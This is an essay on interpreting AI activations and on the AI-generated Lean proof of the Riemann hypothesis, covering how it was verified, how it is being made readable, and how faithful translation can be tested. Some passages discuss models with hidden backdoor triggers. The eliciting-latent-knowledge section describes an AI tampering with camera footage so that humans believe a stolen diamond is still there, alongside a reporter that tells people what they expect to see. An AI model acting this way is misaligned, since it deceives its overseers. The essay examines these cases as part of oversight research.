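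Some philosophers deny that AI systems believe or want anything. Cappelen and Dever doubted that familiar systems have anything like desires. Chalmers replies that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal, whether or not it has a mind. A log of goals and models that don't require a mind could still help people predict what a system will do. A bigger difficulty is that nobody has a complete theory of what makes an internal state a belief about one thing rather than another. Most theories appeal to what causes the state, what the state causes, or both, much as Yetman's conditions do. Many also hold that the answer depends partly on the system's surroundings, in which case activations alone would not be enough to determine what a state is about.

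### How much detail?

Researchers who study a network's mechanism and those who look for useful summaries of the network disagree about what would count as understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues, who favour summaries, describe two versions of the opposing view. The first is that a complete map of a model's features and circuits, with the function of each, would explain all of its decisions. (A circuit is a group of connected parts that perform a step of the computation.) The second is that the best explanation is an exact account of the mechanism with as little abstraction as possible.

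Critics object that maps of a network's parts don't scale to large models, and that even a complete map might not help. Biologists have mapped all the connections between neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, but still don't understand how the worm works as a whole. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the map of a network would include what each part does, and researchers can stop, alter and rerun a network much more easily than a worm. The problem of scale is harder to answer. Someone who spent one second reading each label in a dictionary of 34 million features would need more than a year, without sleep, and would then have to work out how the features interact.

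Hewitt and colleagues also question whether there is any natural place to stop adding detail, since an exact account could describe layers, units, the code, the silicon or the atoms in the silicon. Everyone agrees that describing atoms would be absurd, but this shows only that some levels are too detailed, not that circuits are. Their better objection is that researchers who split a network into parts don't consider what people can learn. Even a correct list of parts may be outside anyone's zone of proximal development.

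Detail matters most when a summary might miss something dangerous. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model can't put some of the information in its activations into words at all. A model with a *backdoor*, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave when it encounters a certain trigger, may be unable to describe the trigger even though researchers can find it by examining the model's mechanism. The paper's descriptions of activations also reveal only what a model represents at one point, not what algorithm it is using.

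Chalmers sees no need to choose a single level. An account of the algorithm will often predict a system's behaviour better, but an account of its goals can give reasons people can follow. How much detail is enough depends on what someone wants to do. The label "contractions with 'n't'" for a feature that responds to "can't" is good enough for a person browsing a dictionary, but it would mislead an engineer who switches the feature off and expects the model to stop writing "don't".

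## Proofs that were checked before anyone understood them

A proof written in Lean can be hard to read but easy to check, the reverse of a description of a model's activations. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no readable paper. Other people confirmed within a day that it was correct, but nobody understood all of it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

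The Riemann hypothesis states that the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that this gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge's proof also covers Dirichlet *L*-functions, which encode the primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, just as the zeta function encodes all primes.

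Alpöge released only the Lean code because he thought a written version would be unreadable. He said it would be more than 250,000 pages long, but later called that figure a joke, as Futurism reported on 28 November 2026.

### What the checks established

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Lean turns every proof into a chain of very small steps, and a program called the *kernel* accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, or on whether anyone has read it. Most Lean projects build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems from across mathematics.

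Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered all four on 21 November:

1. *Is the formal statement correct?* It is Mathlib's own definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had examined carefully.
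2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and uses only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, which assumes standard set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

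The third question matters because a library could define its own, simpler zeta function and prove the hypothesis about that. A library could also declare the hypothesis as an axiom and then prove it in one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ruled out the second possibility by listing the three axioms that the main theorems depend on, all of which are standard in Lean.

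The exported proof file is about 62 gigabytes. One independent checker checked it in 28 minutes on a large computer, and another took just over three minutes. Five of the 175,187 modules exceeded a third checker's step limit, but passed when Sutherland raised it.

### What no program can check

A program can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person has to judge whether this statement is what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Fortunately, there is very little to read. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the formal statements one clause at a time. In ordinary notation, Mathlib's version is that for every complex number $s$,

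$$\zeta(s) = 0, \quad s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \quad s \neq 1 \;\Longrightarrow\; \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Without the second condition, the statement would be false, because the zeta function equals zero at −2, whose real part is not ½.

The third condition excludes 1, where the zeta function has no value. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns zeta a value at 1 that has no mathematical meaning, about −0.977. The first announced version of the formal statement didn't exclude 1, and Buzzard and another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been zero, 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. Since the value isn't zero, the condition makes no difference.

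A mistake that makes a statement false does limited harm, because nobody can then prove it. A mistake that leaves the statement true but too weak would be worse. For example, if one of the conditions were impossible to satisfy, the theorem would be trivially true, and every kernel would accept a proof of it.

The statements about Dirichlet *L*-functions deserve more care than the one about the zeta function, because they came with Alpöge's release and fewer people have reviewed them. The original proof and a later, shorter one use different versions of Mathlib, and the same text can mean different things in each because its terms depend on Mathlib's definitions. Sutherland found that the top-level definitions were the same in both but some lower-level ones differed, and he hasn't formally checked that they are equivalent.

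This is itself a small translation problem, because someone has to turn a human concept into a formal one and make sure that both refer to the same thing. The task is manageable here because the statement is about twenty lines long and people already understand the hypothesis. A formal proof can also fail to match the written proof published with it. Three researchers cited by Torres reported such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, but Alpöge had not published a written proof.

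### Making the proof readable

Mathematicians began trying to explain the code on the day it came out. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated map of the code, divides the proof into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

1. Take certain weighted sums over the primes up to $x$ and subtract their expected values. The result $G(x)$ satisfies $G(x) \le x^{1/2 + 9\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ can be as small as anyone likes, so it can't rise much above $\sqrt{x}$. This holds throughout certain stretches of the number line, and there are such stretches as far out as anyone cares to look.
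2. If the zeta function had a zero with a real part greater than ½, the sums would break through this ceiling in one of those stretches. So it has no such zeros.
3. Apart from the negative even numbers, zeros come in mirror-image pairs. A zero with real part 0.3 would have a partner with real part 0.7, which the second step rules out. The remaining zeros must therefore have real part ½.

The second and third steps use methods that number theorists know well. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

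Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote it with help from the AI models Claude, Codex and Gemini. The guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It then reduces this inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical terms, but doesn't prove any of them outright. It also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses. Readers can see how the argument ends, but they have to trust the Lean code for its hardest part.

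Volunteers also tried to shorten the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that deleting everything the final theorems never use would have removed at most about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. The volunteers did learn that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the code, or a little over a million lines. The rest builds tools for that argument, including many established theories not yet in Mathlib.

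On 25 November, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a complete rewrite he had produced with colleagues and Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, roughly 220 times shorter than the original. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, roughly 57 times shorter, and includes documentation and a reader's guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud computer, while the compact edition takes one or two hours on an ordinary machine. Rubinstein confirmed that the compact edition proves the same five theorems, and six kernels accepted it.

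Jay estimates that a written version of the compact proof would run to fewer than 1,300 pages. Jay got this number by scaling down the 250,000-page figure, so the estimate is unreliable if that figure was a joke.

On 1 December, the mathematician Jack Thorne gave a talk on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which has offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000, called the announcement historic in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), but expected an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding". The principles behind its prize rules concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding, and so far the proof clearly has only the first.

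### More digested proofs

On the day of the release, the mathematician Terence Tao listed three new results in order of how "digested" they were (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The first is a proof that a flow governed by the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down in a finite time. It came with a paper that people could read.

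The second result is similar but concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity. Its paper was technically readable, and the strategy was clearly to use a computer to build an approximate solution that keeps its shape as it shrinks, then prove that an exact solution exists nearby. Tao thought it still needed a professional write-up. He put the Riemann proof last because it existed only in Lean.

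All three results relied heavily on AI, had Lean proofs, and involved Alpöge. So the use of AI doesn't explain why the Riemann proof was so much harder to understand. One difference is that Alpöge and his colleagues had written papers for the first two. Another is that the Navier–Stokes proof followed a route experts had expected, so they already knew roughly what each part was for. Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

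People can use a theorem before anyone understands its proof. For example, mathematicians have known for decades that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds for Dirichlet *L*-functions, an odd number $n$ is prime whenever it passes a certain quick check for every base up to $2(\ln n)^2$. For a 100-digit number, that means about 105,000 bases. This primality test no longer depends on an unproved assumption, and people can use it without reading any of the Lean proof. But mathematicians would need to know the proof's methods to use them on another problem.

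### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible and shareable. They think proofs are special because a reader can in principle check every step alone, and so can believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Proofs written by people usually have gaps and sometimes contain small mistakes. The standard explanation of why they still convince people is that someone could expand them into complete formal proofs, which makes formal proofs look like the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede believe the flood of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal.

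Having to take someone's word is less of a problem with a Lean proof than it first appears. Anyone with a large enough computer can download the proof and run the checkers Sutherland lists. They would then be relying on several independently written programs instead of on Alpöge, but they still wouldn't learn why the theorem is true. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

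Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, although a reader of the blog Persiflage says that nobody understands its full proof, which takes up more than 10,000 journal pages. Different people wrote and understood different parts of that proof, but when Alpöge released his, it may have had parts that no person had ever read.

A readable proof may also be wrong. On the same day, a Stanford mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. These reports don't settle whether the proof is correct, since AI models often make serious objections to errors that are easy to fix, as Persiflage (2026) points out in *Initial Thoughts on RH*. Experts can read and discuss the draft without yet knowing whether it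 is correct, whereas they know that the Lean proof is correct but can't yet read it.

Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, told *The New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Persiflage argues that Conrad's objection belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Now that mathematicians have the proof, Persiflage says, they can all try to read it, and "the work on RH can begin".

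Whether to call the Lean code a proof is partly a question of terminology, but there is also a more practical disagreement about how much the code is worth before anyone can explain it. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) takes its title from programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now and cause extra work later. Cohn considers an impenetrable solution "barely progress at all". He argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out which questions they need answered.

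Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the ABC conjecture. He writes that even if it is valid, it hasn't had the impact one would hope for, because other mathematicians haven't been able to fully understand it. The Riemann proof is in a better position because mathematicians don't need to spend years finding out whether it is correct and can put all their effort into learning from it.

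Someone still has to explain a discovery, but mathematicians get less credit for that than for making one. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned in the past. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao similarly argued for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digestion, which includes giving a result its "right proof rather than its first proof".

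### Understanding as compression

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that much of the difficulty of understanding a proof comes from its size, measured relative to a library of definitions and theorems that readers share. Anything already in the library doesn't count toward that size. A proof becomes shorter, and on this view easier to understand, when it uses the library well and names the patterns it repeats.

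Suppose that a text about arithmetic never uses the word "prime". Each time, it spells out "whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself", which is 12 words. If the text mentions primes 50 times, that takes 600 words. Introducing the word costs 13 words for the definition, and then only 50 for the 50 uses, or 63 in total. A reader who already knows the word doesn't need the definition, so the total is 50. In general, for a description of $k$ words that a text uses $n$ times, the comparison is

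$$nk \quad \text{against} \quad n + k + 1$$

A name isn't always worth introducing. If the text mentions primes only once, describing them in full takes 12 words, while defining the name and using it once takes 14.

Definitions shorten a text much more when they build on each other. If each new definition uses the previous one twice, writing everything out takes two copies of the first idea at the next level, four at the one after, and $2^8 = 256$ after eight levels. A text without names for those eight ideas could be hundreds of times longer than necessary. Letovsky thinks AI systems may produce long proofs for this kind of reason.

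He also cites *Compression Is All You Need* (2026), in which Aksenov and colleagues apply a similar idea to mathematics as a whole. There are far more true statements than anyone could want to know. In one of their models, the interesting ones are extremely rare and differ from the rest in how much they help to compress everything else. This would explain why mathematicians name some patterns and ignore others. It also resembles the argument by Hewitt and colleagues that words survive when they are neither too specific nor too vague.

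The shortened Riemann proof gives this theory some support. Deleting unused code would have cut its length by at most 8 per cent, but rewriting the proof cut it by more than 99 per cent, so nearly all the extra length was in code that the theorems used. At least some of that extra length was probably repetition that better definitions could remove. But Sernau's team may also have found shorter arguments, or made more use of Lean's tools for filling in routine steps, so repetition may not explain the whole reduction.

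The proof's effective length also depends on what the reader already knows. Much of the original code, which ran to 17 million lines, built theories that Mathlib lacked but that some number theorists have known for years. Those specialists could skip whole theories and go straight to the final argument, while a student would need to learn the theories first.

But the two new editions show that the shortest version isn't always the easiest to read. The readable edition has about four times as many lines of code as the compact one, excluding documentation. Sernau's team evidently thought that readers needed some of what the compact edition leaves out. A short proof can also give little insight, for example if it ends in a calculation that happens to give the right answer. Letovsky accepts that criteria besides size may matter, and that being comprehensible may not be the same as giving insight.

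### Alien ideas or sheer length?

A long proof needn't contain unfamiliar concepts. Alpöge's account suggests that much of the central idea is familiar. He describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 gave an elementary proof of a version of the Riemann hypothesis for certain equations. Stepanov's method counts an equation's solutions in a finite number system with $q$ elements, where about $q$ solutions are expected.

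The method constructs a polynomial that equals zero at every solution, and does so $M$ times over. For example, $(x-3)^2$ equals zero twice at 3, because its derivative is also zero there. This number of times is called the *multiplicity*. A polynomial can't have more zeros, counted with multiplicity, than its degree. So if there are $N$ solutions, $M \times N$ can't exceed the degree. Keeping the degree as low as possible leads, if one ignores constants, to

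$$N \le q + M + \frac{q}{M}$$

When $q$ is about 10,000, the last two terms add up to about 1,010 whether the multiplicity is 10 or 1,000. Their sum is smallest, about 200, when the multiplicity is 100, the square root of $q$. The number of solutions can then exceed its expected value only by an amount comparable to $\sqrt{q}$, just as the Riemann hypothesis limits the error in counting primes up to $x$ to roughly $\sqrt{x}$.

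This doesn't carry over directly to ordinary primes, because whole numbers don't have derivatives as polynomials do, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute for multiplicity. They used a long chain of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that for a sum of length $X$, the chain should have about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts. Alpöge expected this to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but also asked what else the chain's length could have been.

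The suggestion was surprising, but Alpöge could state it in a sentence, in terms number theorists already used, and could see why it fitted. In this respect, it resembles many of AlphaZero's concepts, which Schut and colleagues think are mostly known ideas in new settings. Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work in two large areas of number theory, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. If so, hardly anyone knows all the background. Alpöge wrote that he had little mastery of one of the main subjects.

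The main obstacles so far therefore seem to be the proof's length and its reliance on more background than any one reader has. People can overcome both by shortening the proof, dividing it among specialists and teaching the missing background. But this judgement is early, because nobody has yet explained the inequality that is the hardest part of the proof, where an unfamiliar concept would most likely appear. Alpöge also wrote that there were tens of moments like the one with the theta lifts, but described only that one in any detail.

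Nothing in the proof can be untranslatable in the strict sense that Davidson discussed. Each definition depends on earlier ones, leading back to Mathlib, which people wrote. A patient reader could keep replacing unfamiliar terms with their definitions until only familiar terms were left. The result might be far too long to follow, like the explanation of the chess resignation that the child in Edward's example couldn't understand.

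Claude also wrote the Lean proof, and the proof may not show how Claude found it. Whatever concept led Claude to propose a chain of that length may not correspond to any definition in the code, so mathematicians could understand every line without learning that concept. To look for it, researchers would have to study Claude's activations while it worked on the problem, much as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero's.

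## How to tell whether a translation is faithful

Suppose researchers studied Claude's activations and obtained a clear English account of the concept behind its suggestion about theta lifts. The account might convince mathematicians and still be wrong, because people easily accept an account that matches their expectations, and the system may represent something different.

### The diamond in the vault

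*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera always show a diamond. The video would look fine, but the system could predict it correctly only if it represented the tampering somewhere in its activations.

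Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the network trained to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the system's internal states. People can supply training answers only for cases they can judge, and two different reporters would fit those answers. The *direct translator* puts what the system represents into human terms. For example, if the system tracks what is at each point in space, it finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault. The *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

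| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | A diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can reliably label only the first two cases, so both reporters get the same score in training. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it makes the same mistake.

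### Attempts to separate the reporters

Someone who plans the tampering knows what happened even if nobody watching could tell, so they could label cases that fool everyone else. A reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get those cases wrong. But a reporter that simulated a very thorough viewer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get them right and still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows.

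AI assistants could teach people more physics, but people might never catch up, because finding useful patterns by training a network may take far fewer resources than any process people can follow. People could also try to adopt the system's own model of the world. But that model might predict videos extremely well without containing anything that corresponds to a diamond, and then people couldn't use it to say where the diamond is.

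Researchers could instead penalise features that only the human simulator should have. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, which seems more complicated than a list of correspondences. But the list gets more complicated as the system's model gets larger and stranger, so the simulator could eventually be the simpler of the two.

Another proposal penalises a reporter that can answer only after the system has computed the whole video, since the direct translator needs only what the system has worked out about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues imagine a robber who first makes sure that the camera will always show a diamond, and later decides whether to steal it. The system can then work out what people will believe before it works out what happens to the diamond, so the penalty favours a reporter that predicts people's beliefs over the direct translator.

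The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* suggests rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter could earn this reward by making its answers partly random.

Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one possible system on which it fails. Their counterexamples show that these methods aren't guaranteed to work, but don't show that real networks usually learn the human simulator. In practice, according to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common approach is some version of asking the model what it thinks. Activation oracles, like the original reporter, have to generalise from cases with known answers. There is some evidence of a related fault in Li and colleagues' verbalizer, which tended to give answers that suited fictional people's names instead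 of reporting what the other model had learned.

### New cases and round trips

A translation should also work on cases that weren't used to make it. Trying new cases can expose a translation that only fits its original examples, or a label that is too broad. But new cases can't distinguish the two reporters unless some of them would fool people and somebody knows the right answer. Researchers can create such cases by teaching a model facts that nobody would guess, as Li and colleagues did. A translator that reports these planted facts correctly may still fail on concepts that researchers didn't plant.

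Translating back tests whether a translation keeps enough information to recover the original. If $f$ translates and $g$ translates back, the test is whether

$$g(f(x)) = x$$

Any $f$ that gives different outputs for different inputs can pass, as long as $g$ undoes it. Suppose a French–English dictionary translates *sel* (salt) as "sugar" and *sucre* (sugar) as "salt", and its English–French half makes the same swap. A French cake recipe translated into English and back will match the original word for word, but the English version will have salt and sugar swapped.

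Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made this kind of swap less likely by first training their models on summaries in ordinary English, but the models' descriptions still contained false details.

### Intervening on the concept

Tasting the cake would reveal the swap. The corresponding test for a network is to change the state that supposedly represents a concept and see whether the network's behaviour changes as the translation predicts.

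*Causal abstraction* is a formal version of this test. Researchers write down a simple algorithm that they think the network carries out and specify which part of the activations represents each variable. They then check whether changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching activations.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a network receives two pairs of items and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. Suppose the network receives A, A and B, C. The answer is "no" because only the left pair matches. Researchers suspect that a certain part of the activation represents whether the left pair matches. They run the network on D, E and F, F, copy that part of the activation, and paste it into the run on A, A and B, C.

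If they are right, the network should now behave as though neither pair matched, and answer "yes". It can't get "yes" by copying the answer from the second run, because that answer was also "no". Researchers call such a swap an *interchange intervention*. They score an interpretation by the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, since a probe may find information that the network contains but never uses. But even if an interpretation gets a perfect score, other interpretations might get one too.

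### Many interpretations that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for rival interpretations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is whether two binary inputs differ. A network could compute this in several ways. It could check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. It could also check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". Both methods always give the same answer, but a translator would name different concepts for each.

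Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits within this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. They also used interchange interventions to look for places where the network might carry out either of two candidate algorithms. They found 159 places with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

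They count two explanations as incompatible if both have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but give different algorithms or locate the same algorithm in different places. A difference in location may not matter much to a translator, since a network could contain two copies of one concept, but a difference in algorithm matters more because it changes the translation's content.

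The problem got worse in larger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations was 38 with two units per layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. These networks are tiny, and a language model trained on far richer data might allow fewer rival interpretations. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

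These results extend Quine's problem of incompatible translation manuals to evidence from inside the speaker. Quine also believed that there is no fact about which manual is right, but the results don't show this.

Sutter and colleagues prove a more general result. To run an interchange intervention, researchers need an *alignment map*, a reversible function that rearranges an activation into separate variables they can swap. Most studies allow only linear maps, in keeping with the linear representation hypothesis. Sutter and colleagues show that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it, under four further conditions:

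- It is possible to list all the inputs, as it is for texts.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- For every possible answer, each layer has some state that produces it.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.

Roughly, if an activation preserves everything about the input, a powerful enough map can compute what the algorithm would do and select a state that makes the network give that answer. The map has then solved the task itself. The human simulator has a similar fault because it also supplies an answer it was supposed to find in the system.

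Sutter and colleagues saw this happen in practice. They trained maps for language models on sentences that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The model has to supply the other name. Complex maps scored 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. But they scored low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing maps on cases unlike their training data therefore catches some of these false successes.

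Linear maps followed the models' real abilities more closely, but they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. They also miss any concept that the network doesn't represent linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Repeating the whole procedure on an untrained network is a useful precaution. If the score there is just as high, the original score is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

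### A checked proof and a different written one

Lean doesn't free mathematics from these problems, because a proof that it accepts may not match the written one.

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the proof used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x = 0$ it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

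They then compared OpenAI's written proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can break down with the Lean code released alongside it. The written proof has an estimate of the form

$$\lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_m \le C_m \lVert F \rVert_{m+4}$$

where the closest Lean version has

$$\lVert N^{-1}F \rVert_m \le K_m \lVert F \rVert_{m+5}$$

Here $N^{-1}F$ is the solution of an equation involving a given function $F$, and $\lVert F \rVert_m$ is the maximum size of $F$ and its derivatives up to order $m$. $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants that don't depend on $F$. The paper's estimate uses four extra derivatives of $F$ to bound the solution, and the Lean estimate uses five, so the Lean estimate is weaker.

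The second mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how much two solutions differ. The Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies from place to place, and the Lean code derives it by a different argument.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem, because Lean accepted a complete proof of it, and that proof evidently works with the weaker estimate. Bastounis and colleagues question only whether the Lean code verifies the written proof, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. People who want to understand why solutions break down will read the paper, and a step in it could be wrong even though the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues therefore want the paper to be peer reviewed like any other proof. Translating the Lean code back into English wouldn't remove the need for review, because somebody would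 have to check that translation too.

AI systems can't yet reliably judge whether a translation is faithful. Bastounis and colleagues describe a 2026 project in which Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. AI systems did most of the checks for faithfulness. The project counted 56 per cent of the target statements in one book as translated, but a member of the Lean community who looked through those translations couldn't find one without a fatal error.

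### A theorem about faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a limit on what any program that translates mathematics into Lean can do. A textbook might define $n$ as the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers, set $r = 1/(n+1)$, and remark that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$. The remark is trivial if $n$ exists. But if the equation has a solution for every natural number, neither $n$ nor $r$ exists, and Bastounis and colleagues hold that the remark has no faithful translation.

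Lean may accept an unfaithful translation. For example, the equation $x_1 + x_2 - n = 0$ has the solution $x_1 = n$, $x_2 = 0$ for every $n$, so there is no smallest exception. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty, much as Mathlib gives the zeta function a meaningless value at 1. A careless translation would therefore set $n = 0$ and $r = 1$, and Lean would confirm the remark.

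For equations with nine or more unknowns besides $n$, no program can always tell whether $n$ exists. This would be true even if the program could use an imaginary device that tells whether any given program will ever stop (the halting problem). More elaborate definitions make the problem harder, without limit. Bastounis and colleagues conclude informally that faithful translation by AI is harder than any computational problem.

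The theorem rules out a program that always gives a verdict and is never wrong, but not one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Few textbooks define numbers in this way. The theorem also assumes that a faithful translator must find out whether $n$ exists. A translator could instead make the textbook's hidden assumption explicit by writing "if there is a smallest such $n$, then …", just as someone can translate a sentence about the king of France without finding out whether France has a king.

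The theorem doesn't apply directly to machine concepts, since it is about turning human mathematics into Lean. The examples are more relevant, because they show how a translator can pass a strict test by changing the meaning. If researchers reward a translator only for passing, they should expect it to do this.

### Translation without paired examples

Most of these tests are easier to apply if someone already knows a few correct translations. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) study what is possible when nobody does, as with the calls of sperm whales. In their theory, a learner has texts in the unknown language and a model of which English texts are plausible. The learner considers a range of possible translators and picks the one whose translations are most plausible overall.

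They illustrate this with three Welsh sentences: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog* and *bwytaodd siarc eog*. Suppose a learner knows from English that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat tiny crustaceans. *Bwytaodd* is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only one English sentence uses the same animal twice, so *siarc* is "shark". That makes *eog* "salmon" and *bennog* "herring".

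Their first model generalises this example. Each language is a network of concepts joined by facts, such as which animals eat which. With a probability of at least 99 per cent, the share of texts that the learner gets wrong is at most a constant times

$$\frac{\log n}{d\,\alpha^2} + \sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m\,\alpha^2}}$$

$r$ is the number of concepts in the unknown language, $n$ is the number in English, and $m$ is the number of texts. The average number of facts per concept is $d$, and $\alpha$ measures how well the two languages agree on the facts, up to a maximum of 1. More texts reduce the second term but not the first, which reflects ambiguities that no amount of text would resolve. Halving $\alpha$ requires four times as large a $d$ to keep the first term the same. For a given level of agreement, a more complex language is therefore easier to translate.

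The second model makes no assumptions about the structure of the unknown language. It assumes that both languages exclude some of the same nonsense, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error is then at most a constant times

$$\frac{\ln |\Theta|}{\alpha \min(m, |T|)}$$

where $|\Theta|$ is the number of translators the learner can choose from, $|T|$ measures how many texts the language contains, and $\alpha$ is now the share of possible texts that both languages exclude. The translator must be simple compared with the language.

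Both results assume that a correct translator is among the options, that different texts always have different translations, and that the correct translations are plausible English. The first also assumes that the facts are random and that every concept in the unknown language has an exact English counterpart. Neither accounts for the time needed to find the best translator. Goldwasser and colleagues say that their models aren't meant to describe real languages accurately, and they tested the models only on artificial data.

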